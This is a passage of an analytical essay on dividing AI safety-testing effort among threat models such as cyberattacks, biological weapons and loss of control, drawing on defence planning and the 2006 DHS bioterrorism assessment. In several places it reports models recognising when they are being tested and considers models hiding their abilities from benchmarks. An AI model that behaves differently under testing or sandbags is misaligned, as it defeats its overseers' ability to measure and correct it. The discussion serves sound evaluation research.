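This is a strong result for common misbehaviour, but testers can learn little from it about catastrophes. If a model fails disastrously once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Testers still need difficult, artificial tests for rare and severe harms, even though they cannot use these tests to estimate how often the harms will occur.

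### Whether the defence argument carries over

The defence argument for capabilities-based planning goes roughly as follows when applied to AI. Testers do not know which harm will happen or how, so the real event will probably differ from the few scenarios they prepare in detail. Some abilities matter in many scenarios, so tests of them will be useful in most cases, and a small set of well-chosen tests can cover the situations between those tested. A team should therefore put much of its effort into tests of these shared abilities under varied circumstances.

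The uncertainty is at least as great for AI as for defence. The table supports the claim that abilities overlap, but the claim about situations in between is doubtful. In Davis's invasion example, the defenders' task gets steadily harder as the enemy gets faster, whereas AI abilities are much less even. A model may fail two test cases and still succeed at one that seems to lie between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.

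Unlike military forces, which deter and fight, tests only provide information, so their value depends on how the developer responds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside testers. It found a specific and proportionate public response from the company for only 25 of them, or 14%. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so 14% is a pessimistic estimate of how often they act. If the developer in the running example fixed only 14% of the flaws that the team found, the choice of planning method would hardly matter, since the loss at the low probability would be 1.91 with the even split and 1.87 with the shared tests.

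Test results can also influence which problems other people work on. harrymayne1 argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that tests direct scarce researchers and grants towards particular problems, so a test that exaggerates one threat draws effort away from others. A misleading shared test could do this for several threats at once.

The difference in timescale favours threat-based testing. A country that buys the wrong ships may have to keep them for decades, whereas a team can usually rewrite a bad test scenario within weeks. Relying on point scenarios is therefore a less serious mistake in AI evaluation than in defence. One exception is the eight-week laboratory trial, which also needed an equipped laboratory and ethics board approval. Outside testers who get a model for only a few days also have little time to change anything before release.

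"Capability" also means something different in AI evaluation. Defence planners build capabilities and want more of them, but AI evaluators measure capabilities that belong to the model, and a high score is usually bad news. This makes a spanning set less reassuring. An army that completes a realistic exercise has shown that it can do the task, but a model may fail a test only because the prompt was poor. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

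In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a military force is the team's ability to find flaws. To follow Davis closely, the team would also measure this ability, perhaps by planting known flaws in models and checking which ones its tests detect.

Finally, some models can detect when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Defence planners face a similar problem when an enemy hides its strength from spies, but it is worse for AI testers because the same cue may spoil every test they run.

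A test result can still be valid when the model recognizes that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a model made suspicious by the task itself will probably also be suspicious when people give it the same task in real use. An artificial environment that the model would never meet outside a test is a more serious problem. OpenAI's researchers reduced this problem for coding work by giving their simulator the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. Another model then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A general-purpose shared test may not get the effort needed to make it this realistic.

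In the running example, suppose a shared week is still worth half a week for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only a fifth of a week for loss of control because the model recognises the tests. Spending all 60 weeks on shared tests now leaves 0.50 at the low probability and 27.9 at the high one, much worse than the 19.1 from an even split.

The team can do better by spending 40 weeks on shared tests and 20 on realistic tests of loss of control. The shared tests count as 20 weeks of work on cyberattacks, 20 on biological weapons and 8 on loss of control. The first two threats therefore get as much as in the even split, while loss of control gets 28 weeks instead of 20. This leaves 0.76 at the low probability, slightly better than the even split, and 13.1 at the high probability, which is considerably better.

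## Weighting effort by probability and severity

The team chose 40 weeks of shared tests and 20 weeks of realistic ones by trying a mixture and checking how much loss it left. With probability-weighted allocation, the team instead estimates the probability and severity of each harm, then finds the division of effort that leaves the smallest total expected loss.

### Moving weeks until nothing is gained

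The rule is to move effort between threat models until the last week spent on each one removes the same expected loss. A threat model gets no effort if even its first week would remove less than that. If the last week on cyberattacks removes more than the last week on biological weapons, the team can do better by moving a week from biological weapons to cyberattacks. Effort has diminishing returns, so each move gains less than the one before, until moving more effort gains nothing.

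In the running example, a threat model with probability *p* and severity *L* has a remaining expected loss of *p* × *L* × exp(−*x*/20) after *x* weeks. Differentiating this gives the rate at which more work removes loss:

loss removed per extra week = (*p* × *L* / 20) × exp(−*x*/20)

This is just the remaining loss divided by 20. The team should therefore start with the threat that has the largest expected loss, work on it until its remaining loss has fallen to the level of the next largest, and then work on both. If threats A and B both get some effort, the difference between them is

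*x*(A) − *x*(B) = 20 × ln(expected loss of A / expected loss of B)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the expected losses are those with no testing. A threat with twice the expected loss of another gets about 14 more weeks, whether the losses are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200.

The rule comes from the theory of search, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues developed for the US Navy during the Second World War. An aircraft hunting a submarine has limited hours and several areas to search. Koopman worked out how to divide the hours, using the same exponential formula for the chance of finding a submarine in the area where it is hiding. The mathematics is the same if the expected loss from each threat replaces the probability that the submarine is in each area.

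At the lowest probability of loss of control, the team should spend 30 weeks on cyberattacks, 30 on biological weapons and none on loss of control. The 30th week on biological weapons would remove 0.011 of expected loss, while a first week on loss of control would remove only 0.005. At the highest probability, the team should spend all 60 weeks on loss of control. Even the 60th week would remove 0.13 of expected loss, compared with 0.05 for a first week on cyberattacks.

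| Probability of loss of control | Weeks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Loss left | Loss left by an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (lowest) | 30, 30, 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.0022 (geometric midpoint) | 15, 15, 31 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 0.0080 (mean) | 6, 6, 48 | 2.21 | 3.69 |
| 0.05 (highest) | 0, 0, 60 | 4.49 | 19.1 |

The weeks are rounded, and each loss is calculated as if the probability in its row is correct. The rule gives loss of control no weeks if its probability is below about 0.0002, and all 60 if it is above about 0.02. The disputed range extends past both points, so the rule could recommend anywhere from 0 to 60 weeks.

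The amount of effort a threat should get also depends on how well testing works. If testing could not find loss-of-control flaws, the team should spend no time on them, however severe the harm. But a threat that is slow to test can deserve more time. If loss-of-control flaws took twice as long to find, the division at the mean would give them 58 weeks instead of 48, because testing would still find many of them in the later weeks.

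### Why the best guess and the mean differ

The two middle rows of the table describe the same beliefs about loss of control. Suppose the team has a log-uniform prior over the probability from 0.0001 to 0.05, meaning that any two ranges within those limits are equally likely to contain it if they have the same ratio between top and bottom. For example, the probability is as likely to lie between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01. The median is the square root of 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.0022, which someone might reasonably give as a best guess.

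If the probability is log-uniformly distributed between 0.0001 and 0.05, its mean is (0.05 − 0.0001) / ln(0.05/0.0001), or 0.0080, which is 3.6 times the median. There is only a 37% chance that the true probability is above 0.005, but values in that range contribute 90% of the mean. Very low values can't offset them because a probability can't fall below zero.

The rule requires the mean probability because expected loss is proportional to probability. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or zero, the expected loss is the same as if it were 0.005. By its own beliefs, the team should expect a loss of 2.69 if it uses the midpoint and 2.21 if it uses the mean.

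This makes the top of the range very important. Raising the highest plausible probability from 0.05 to 0.1 would increase loss of control's share from 48 weeks to 56, while lowering the bottom of the range tenfold would only reduce it to 44. Testers have little evidence for deciding whether the highest plausible figure is 0.05 or 0.1.

Combining experts' estimates raises the same problem. Suppose nine experts put the probability of loss of control at 0.0001 and a tenth puts it at 0.05. The team would spend no weeks on loss of control if it used their median, 0.0001, and about 42 if it used their mean, 0.0051. Letting one expert move most of the budget is correct if the team has equal confidence in all ten, but the team then has a strong reason to ask how that expert arrived at 0.05. Surveys of biological risk usually report medians, so a team that puts their published figures straight into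 the rule will probably spend too little on the threats where experts disagree most.

### The case for stating the weights

The best argument for the rule is that a team can't avoid weighting the threats. If it divides its 60 weeks evenly, it acts as though loss of control had a probability of 0.001, because an even split is best at that probability. A division of 25, 25 and 10 weeks fits a probability of about 0.0005, and spending no time on loss of control makes sense only below about 0.0002. A team that refuses to estimate the probability still acts on an implicit estimate, but its colleagues can't challenge that estimate because it isn't written down.

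Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates of AI risk. If one expert calls a risk significant and another calls it modest, they may not know whether they disagree. With numbers, they can find the step in the scenario where their estimates differ.

I think is not needed to accept all of this argument, however, because an implied probability is not necessarily a belief.

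A team's division of effort reflects its probability estimates only if the team is trying to minimise expected loss. A team might split its time evenly because its biologists can't test for cyberattacks, or because it cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average. In either case, the split doesn't show how likely the team thinks loss of control is. The argument that a division implies probability estimates is a good reason to write those estimates down, but it doesn't show that they should settle the division.

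### Estimating AI risk step by step

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. The method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 is a detailed attempt to do this for AI, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Existing lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, which the researchers narrow down using past incidents and plausibility. Their cyber study used nine.
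2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using incident records and case studies where they exist.
4. Choose benchmarks whose tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
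6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

Expected damage is roughly the product of the four quantities, so small increases compound. If AI raised each by 20%, the total would slightly more than double. In the cyber study, no single quantity accounted for most of the increase, and AI contributed to both the number of attacks and their success.

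The experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss and revise them, and give a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. To check the figures for attacks without AI, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot wrong numbers in a field with a long record of incidents.

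Murray and colleagues found that their nine human experts, who estimated only one scenario, disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Language models playing experts gave lower, less uncertain estimates of total risk for the same scenario, and the gap widened for more capable AI. The estimates are therefore least settled for the most capable systems, which testers worry about most.

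Murray and colleagues would next assess the quantity whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk, or the disagreement between experts that most affects the total. The rule in the running example has a different aim. If everyone agrees that a harm has a large expected loss, another week spent measuring it is wasted, but a week spent finding and fixing flaws could be very valuable. A team therefore needs to know whether its testing is meant to measure risk or to reduce it.

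The method also takes a lot of expert time, up to a month of part-time work per expert for a single scenario. If part-time means half-time, nine experts would use up to 18 staff-weeks, nearly a third of the example team's budget, before any testing began.

The method is also harder to apply to loss of control, the threat that causes the difficulty in the example, because there is no earlier record of it without AI to use as a baseline. Murray and colleagues add that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably understates risks dominated by rare disasters, which they would model separately. If AI models hid their abilities, every estimate based on benchmarks would be too low.

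### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US government had already tried to rank biological threats by probability and severity. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess these threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS completed its first assessment in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents that terrorists might use.

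It relied on an event tree, a technique from nuclear safety. The tree starts with one event and branches at each later one, and every branch has a probability. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the branch probabilities along the path.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the tree's 17 stages. Terrorists choose a target, an agent, and ways to acquire, produce and transport the agent, and the authorities may stop them at several stages. The tree had about a billion possible paths in principle, but the analysts ran each agent separately and many paths ended early, so the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

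A typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. If it caused 20,000, it would add 0.000002 to the expected number of deaths. DHS added up these contributions for each agent and published each total as a share of the risk from all 28 agents.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. In 2008, a council committee concluded that the assessment should not be a basis for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults in it. The National Academies listed mathematical mistakes, disease models more detailed than the data could support, and a poor account of how terrorists make decisions. Two of the smaller criticisms apply directly to dividing effort.

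One criticism was that DHS reported only relative risk. The committee imagined a new detection system that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, which would not have changed any number in the published ranking. DHS replied that its clients in the White House wanted relative rankings. This is a fair answer for dividing a fixed budget. In the running example, multiplying every expected loss by ten would not change the best division. But a government can't use relative risk to decide how large the budget should be, and a ranking by total risk doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good.

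The other complaint was that DHS had asked its experts for a range for each probability, when only the mean affected the expected deaths. The example team should use 0.0080 for the same reason. DHS (2008) answered that without the ranges, leaders would have thought the ranking of agents was much more certain than it was. The ranges don't affect the result, but they show where better information might change it.

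DHS conceded only one mathematical mistake, in a formula for repeated attacks, and said that it cancelled out of the relative rankings.

### Attackers who choose in response

The committee's most serious objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. Experts estimated the chance that terrorists would pick each target and agent, and the analysts put these numbers into the tree. The committee thought the analysis should produce these probabilities instead, because terrorists watch what the defenders do and look for weak points. The probability that terrorists would choose an agent should change if scientists discover that it is far deadlier than anyone had thought, but in the 2006 tree it stayed the same.

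Several committee members restated the objection for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They argue that the same method would have dismissed the attacks of September 11. Experts would have multiplied a small probability for the World Trade Center as the target by another for aircraft as the weapon, and the result would have looked insignificant. This is not their best argument, because any one detailed plan really is unlikely in advance, and an analyst who adds up all the plans can still find a large total risk. A more serious problem is that defending against one plan can make another more likely.

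Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, later developed a model of this kind. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) treats terrorists as opponents who can observe weaknesses and adapt their plans to them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes a ranking. Agent A would kill 1,000 people and agent B would kill 800. Experts think terrorists would choose A 70% of the time. The government is considering a vaccine that would cut the deaths from A to 200.

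| Assumption about the attacker | Expected deaths without the vaccine | Expected deaths with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A 70% of the time, whatever the defences | 700 from A, 240 from B | 140 from A, 240 from B |
| Always chooses the deadlier agent | 1,000 from A, none from B | None from A, 800 from B |

If attack probabilities are fixed, the vaccine saves 560 lives per attack. If the attacker adapts, it saves only 200, and agent B, which posed no risk before the vaccine, accounts for all the risk. A government following a ranking made before the vaccine would have ignored B.

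The committee suggested several ways to model such an attacker. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then handles the attack with the defenses it has. The National Academies also discuss using a red team to find out how defenders would respond.

### The department's reply

DHS responded to a draft of the report by saying that its experts had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, so the probabilities did reflect an intelligent enemy. This is a reasonable argument for the original numbers, but it doesn't help much once the government buys the vaccine, because the experts based their estimates on the defences in place at the time.

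Its second argument is stronger. DHS said the committee's models amounted to worst-case planning, since they assumed terrorists knew which choices would cause the most deaths, which even the government's own scientists could not always predict. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believed the consequences would be, and nobody had that information. In the example, an attacker might well be unable to tell an agent that kills 1,000 from one that kills 800. An attacker who picked at random would cause 900 expected deaths without the vaccine and 500 with it, so the vaccine would save 400. The committee partly conceded the point, since it described its own approach as giving a conservative estimate of risk.

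DHS also reported that a simpler scoring method, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement is some reassurance about the calculations but less about adaptation, because both methods could miss how terrorists would react to the ranking.

Finally, DHS (2008) commissioned a note from the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, and a poll of seven experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on them alone and wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The experts were commenting on the technique in general and did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so the poll is stronger evidence for event trees than for how DHS used them.

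*Adversarial risk analysis* is a middle course that treats the attacker as someone with aims but does not assume that each side knows what the other knows. The defender still has to estimate what the attacker believes. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes the method as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis.

### Threats that are unlikely because someone prepared

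Davis distrusts estimated war probabilities because of a related problem. Some wars are improbable because the United States is ready to fight them. If planners cut the forces needed for such a war because it is improbable, they may make it more likely.

Military forces lower the probability of war mainly by deterring an enemy. AI tests have a weaker deterrent effect, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon probably doesn't know how many weeks a developer spent testing for that threat. They may notice the resulting safeguards, though, and switch to a less protected model. A loss-of-control failure caused by a training mistake involves no attacker who could be deterred or switch models.

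Davis's point applies more directly to prevention. The probabilities in the running example are those without any testing, so the calculation will be wrong if the team estimates them from a period when it was already testing.

Suppose the team has been spending 40 weeks on biological weapons, which has reduced the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.00135. A new manager sees the lower figure, assumes it is what the probability would be without testing, and applies the rule with loss of control at its lowest probability. Biological weapons now get about 9 weeks. The real probability of harm rises to 0.0065, nearly five times what it was, because the manager cut the work that was keeping it low.

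Ezell and von Winterfeldt's note contains a reply to both Davis and the committee. Every probability depends on some set of circumstances, so analysts can estimate the risk under present defences and again for each change they are considering. Their example is equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles and would also discourage terrorists from trying to use such missiles. An AI team could likewise estimate the probability of each harm at each level of testing.

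This answers the objection in principle, but it requires many more estimates. If work on one threat can shift attackers to another, the team has to estimate the probability of every threat under each division of effort. Even in blocks of 20 weeks, there are ten ways to divide 60 weeks among three threats, so the team needs 30 probabilities instead of three. Ezell and von Winterfeldt point out that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones, which should help. A team might be fairly confident that 20 weeks of testing would halve the risk of loss of control, but to compare that work with testing for cyberattacks, it would still need to know whether the initial probability was 0.05 or 0.0001.

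## Guaranteeing effort for severe cases of unknown likelihood

A team that cannot tell whether the probability of loss of control is 0.05 or 0.0001 still has to divide its 60 weeks. The worst-case rule, minimax regret and the guaranteed minimum all let it do so without settling on one probability. These methods require different information, and in the running example they produce very different allocations.

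### Three rules that do without a single probability

The worst-case rule picks the division whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats a decision as a game against nature, which is assumed to choose the most damaging state of the world. In the running example, every division has its worst result when loss of control has its highest probability, 0.05. The best division at that probability spends all 60 weeks on loss of control and none on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

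Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and found the rule far too pessimistic. He proposed measuring each choice's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Under minimax regret, an evaluator chooses the division of effort whose largest regret is smallest.

To apply it, the team only has to check the two ends of the probability range, because the largest regret always falls at one of them. Moving weeks to loss of control lowers the regret at the high end and raises it at the low end, so the best compromise makes the two equal. With perfect hindsight the team could get the loss down to 4.49 at the high end and 0.55 at the low end. If *x* is the number of weeks on loss of control, the regrets are equal when

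(50 − 0.1) × exp(−*x*/20) = 4.49 − 0.55

which gives about 51 weeks for loss of control and 4.6 for each of the others.

A guaranteed minimum is effort reserved for a threat model regardless of its estimated likelihood. In the table, the team reserves 10 weeks for loss of control and divides the rest as if its probability were the lowest.

| Rule | Weeks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Loss left at the low probability | Loss left at the high probability | Largest regret |
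|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20, 20, 20 | 0.77 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 10 weeks | 25, 25, 10 | 0.63 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| Minimax regret | 4.6, 4.6, 51 | 1.60 | 5.54 | 1.05 |
| Worst-case rule | 0, 0, 60 | 2.00 | 4.49 | 1.46 |

Minimax regret looks very good here, but it relies on probabilities more than it seems to. It gives the same division that probability weighting would give if loss of control had a probability of 0.010, which is not far from the mean of 0.0080. Like probability weighting, it depends mostly on the top of the range. Raising the highest plausible probability to 0.1 increases loss of control's share to 55 weeks, while lowering the bottom of the range to zero only reduces it to 50.

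The team can guarantee a minimum without estimating a range of probabilities. It only has to judge that the harm is severe and that testing might find something. But the rule doesn't settle how large the minimum should be or what to do with the other weeks, so it has to be combined with another rule. Compared with spending nothing on loss of control, spending 10 weeks on it raises the expected loss by 0.09 at the low probability and lowers it by 19.5 at the high one, though the remaining 30.9 is still terrible.

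RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes robust decision making, a modern method related to these rules. Analysts test a proposed plan under many combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which it does badly. They then improve the plan, or ask the people in charge whether those conditions are plausible enough to justify guarding against them. In the example, an even split stays within one unit of the best possible result unless the probability of loss of control is above about 0.006. People who cannot agree on the probability might still agree on whether it could plausibly be above 0.006.

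### The argument for covering improbable catastrophes

The case for guaranteeing some effort has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so nobody can correct the division of effort after the first one.
2. Estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable.
3. A first look at a threat is cheap and informative.
4. A team should therefore look at every threat of this kind, however unlikely it seems.

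If the severity of 1,000 already reflects the fact that people could never regain control, the team cannot use the same fact to justify adding more weeks. The premise also affects whether the team can learn from events. A team can raise its estimate and move some staff after a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, but it may have no chance to correct a mistaken estimate after a permanent loss of control. The premise is weaker for an engineered epidemic, which would be terrible but would probably leave people able to prepare for the next one.

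The second premise is about errors in the analysis. Suppose a team is 95% confident in the reasoning behind its estimate of 0.0001, and thinks the probability would be 0.01 if that reasoning is wrong. The weighted average is about 0.0006, six times the original estimate, and probability weighting now gives loss of control 13 weeks instead of none. So part of the argument for a guarantee is an argument for including possible mistakes in the estimate. The guarantee is more useful to a team that can't say how confident it is in its reasoning, or what the probability would be if the reasoning failed.

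The third premise follows from diminishing returns. In the example, the first 10 weeks on a threat have a 39% chance of finding the flaw, and the next 10 add only 24 percentage points. The first 10 weeks on loss of control are worth spending if that threat's probability is above about 0.0003, only three times the bottom of the range. A first look may also show whether the team can test for the threat at all.

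Together, the premises support giving each severe threat a small fixed share of the budget, but not spending most of the budget on one threat, as the worst-case rule does.

### Imaginary disasters and stipulated severity

One objection to the worst-case rule is that anyone can imagine a disaster and claim effort for it without evidence. Suppose a colleague adds a fourth threat to the example, with a severity of 100,000 and a probability that nobody can prove is below 0.001. The rule then gives the new threat 37 weeks and cuts loss of control to 23.

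Severity estimates cause the same problem even when no threat model is added. The severity of 1,000 for loss of control is an assumption, and a team could defend 10,000 about as well. With 10,000, minimax regret gives loss of control 59 weeks instead of 51. A fixed minimum of 10 weeks doesn't depend on the severity figure. This is probably its best feature, since people who believe in a threat have reason to rate it as more severe.

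The minimum still needs a filter, because a long enough list of disasters would use up the budget. Filtering by likelihood brings back the original disagreement. *Building a Contingency Menu* (Goss, 2005) describes a series of American tabletop exercises in 2002 meant to clarify the Pentagon's role in homeland security. The participants could not agree which attacks were most likely. They settled on nine very broad scenarios, such as "attack on a port", added many variations to each, and made little progress on the planning.

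Having no filter can be just as bad. In the months before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the White House's Homeland Security Council ran exercises for Cabinet members. One combined two nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions with a Category 5 hurricane on the East Coast and a magnitude 8 earthquake on the West Coast. Mayer and Carafano (2007) report in *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* that a senior official called these scenarios the "Book of Revelations". The lessons were either obvious beforehand or called for more money than any president could request. An exercise might show that the country needed 20,000 extra hospital beds for burn victims, along with the staff and supplies to treat them.

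Mayer, who had held senior posts at DHS, and Carafano call the scenarios largely implausible. But even if the scenarios had been likely, the exercises would have been a poor use of time, because no result could have changed what anyone did. This suggests a filter that doesn't require agreement on probabilities. A threat model gets a guaranteed minimum of effort if somebody can describe the steps from an AI system to the harm, a test can measure at least one of those steps, and a bad result would change what the developer does. The colleague with the fourth threat would have to show that it meets all three conditions before getting any weeks.

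The filter excludes dangers that nobody has described, and a persuasive writer can get a weak threat model past it by making the model sound detailed. Davis wants defence planners to avoid paranoia but still anticipate dangers that nobody has yet seen. He recommends that they assess an adversary's observed behaviour separately from their own inferences, and that they distinguish spending money on a hedge from taking hasty, irreversible action. For an AI team, ten weeks of testing is a hedge, so an inferred threat may be enough to justify it, but cancelling a release should require much stronger evidence.

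### The smallest effort that gives a usable result

Thin coverage may find nothing, and the example's formula understates this risk because it gives the first week of work the best chance of success. If a team needs 8 weeks to build a test environment before it can find anything, a minimum of 5 weeks is worthless. With 10 weeks, the team would find the flaw less than 10% of the time instead of 39%, and it would need 18 weeks to reach 39%.

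If a team guaranteed 5 weeks to each of 12 severe threats, it would use all 60 weeks without producing a working test. It could still report that it had examined every threat, which might be worse than admitting that it had examined only three.

So a minimum should be the smallest effort that gives a result somebody can act on. To estimate it, the team can decide which finding would justify another safeguard, then work out how large a test could produce that finding and how many weeks the test would take. If there isn't enough time to give every threat its minimum, the team should shorten the list of threats instead of shrinking the minimums. It can cover the dropped threats in alternate years, use another group's results, or say openly that it has not tested for them. It can also look for one piece of work that serves several threats, as American emergency planners tried to do after the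 September 11 attacks.

### The National Planning Scenarios

In December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered DHS to set a national goal for preparedness against all hazards, including terrorism, accidents and natural disasters. DHS borrowed capabilities-based planning from the Pentagon. Its April 2004 concept paper drew heavily on Davis's work and adapted his diagram of the process, according to *Homeland Security and Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005).

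The Homeland Security Council issued summaries of its 15 scenarios in July 2004. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) lists the losses the council projected, which varied widely.

| Scenario | Projected losses |
|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb in a large city | At least 450,000 people evacuated, hundreds of billions of dollars |
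| Pandemic influenza | 87,000 deaths, $70 billion to $160 billion |
| Chlorine tank explosion | 17,500 deaths |
| Major hurricane | 1,000 deaths, 1 million people evacuated |
| Improvised bombs | 100 deaths |
| Foot-and-mouth disease in livestock | No human casualties, hundreds of millions of dollars |

According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), DHS officials said they had focused on the consequences of each event instead of its probability because terrorism was so uncertain. Every scenario shaped the preparations whatever its likelihood, much as it would under a guaranteed minimum. The introduction to the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes the aim as a minimum number of credible scenarios that would cover the range of responses the country might need, so the 15 scenarios were not simply the worst disasters anyone could think of. This aim is close to Davis's idea of a spanning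 set. It explains why the list included foot-and-mouth disease, which kills nobody but calls for skills that a bombing does not.

The council also left out events for which it thought responders already had well-tested plans, and events whose demands another scenario already covered. These included industrial accidents and floods.

### From 15 scenarios to 36 capabilities

DHS and its advisers listed the tasks that each scenario would require and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. They picked out about 300 as critical, meaning tasks that would save lives, prevent serious damage or decide whether a mission succeeded. They defined 36 target capabilities that together covered the critical tasks. These included search and rescue, firefighting, and giving preventive medicine to a whole population.

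GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorist attacks. DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the tasks would be needed in any scenario. One expert told the auditors that the response at the Pentagon on September 11 had combined five familiar jobs: handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

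This is encouraging evidence for shared preparation, although the wording of the list explains some of the overlap. Two of the shared capabilities were "planning" and "interoperable communications", which almost any emergency needs. The overlap was also much larger among capabilities used after a disaster than among those used before one. Five of the six capabilities that applied only to terrorism were for prevention, such as analysing intelligence and detecting weapons. AI testers mostly do preventive work, so they can probably expect less overlap than emergency services.

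### What reviewers criticised

GAO's main complaint was that the list gave DHS no way to set priorities. The council had chosen the scenarios without regard to probability, so it was unclear how DHS would decide which gap to fill first. DHS replied that it had never meant to rank the scenarios, only to find out what responders would need. That is a good defence of the list, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because DHS also had to distribute money.

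State and local officials objected to the emphasis on terrorism and the amount of detail. According to Caudle, many complained at a workshop in October 2004 that DHS expected every community to help respond to huge attacks that most would never face. The task list for one bombing scenario had about 1,100 entries, 71 of them critical. By April 2005 the combined list had grown to about 1,800.

Caudle (2005), in *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning*, an article drawn from the same research, adds that DHS had borrowed only part of the defence method. The Canadian military, for example, ranked its capabilities as high, medium or low and planned for three overlapping periods of up to 30 years, while DHS had no comparable ranking and set all its scenarios in the present. Caudle, a GAO official writing in a personal capacity, reports the view that it might make more sense to start with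 common emergencies and build capabilities that could expand to meet a catastrophe. DHS had instead assumed that preparing for terrorism would prepare communities for everything else.

DHS had also awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments over four years, primarily to deal with terrorism. Many of the police, fire and health workers whom GAO interviewed thought this emphasis was excessive, and they tried to buy equipment that would also help in ordinary emergencies. GAO spoke to only 69 departments in ten states and did not choose them at random. Congress and the president had both told DHS to give terrorism special emphasis, so the scenarios were not the only cause. Still, the unlikely attacks got most of the money, so a guarantee for such attacks needs a maximum as well as a minimum.

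Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, weeks after GAO published its report. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the auditors' interviews might have predicted the poor response. That claim goes further than the interviews support, since they didn't test whether dividing the money differently would have helped. The scenarios had included a hurricane hitting a major city and displacing a million people, so listing a threat evidently does not ensure that anyone prepares for it adequately.

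### What replaced the scenarios

In March 2011, President Barack Obama replaced the Bush directive with Presidential Policy Directive 8. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* describes the change as an evolution. Planners still listed capabilities, now 32 of them, but relied much less on scenarios to identify them. The government had ignored probability under the Bush directive, but it now moved towards weighting threats by it, using a new *Strategic National Risk Assessment* that defined risk by likelihood as well as consequences.

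It is hard to judge whether this worked better, because the full results of the assessment were classified and the Congressional Research Service thought the published findings were too broad to help much in choosing capabilities. One published finding was that cyberattacks can have catastrophic consequences and set off other hazards.

Some critics wanted to keep the scenarios. The Heritage Foundation's *Two Steps Backward* called the replacement a waste of resources and argued that the government should build on the earlier work. Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller (2012), in *Updating the National Planning Scenarios*, recommended revising the scenarios regularly instead. They argue that choosing scenarios may be a "wicked problem", one that no formula can solve because the answer depends on the values of the people involved. If they are right, no risk assessment will settle the choice, and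 being able to revise the list regularly matters more than getting the first version right.

### A mixed rule

An AI team can combine the guarantee with the other methods and avoid some of DHS's trouble. The combination has four parts:

1. Every severe threat model that passes the filter gets a guaranteed minimum, large enough to give a usable result.
2. Shared tests supply as much of that minimum as they can, and separate tests supply the rest.
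3. The team divides most of the remaining effort by probability and severity, using its mean estimates.
4. It holds back the rest as a reserve and writes down in advance what would make it move the reserve.

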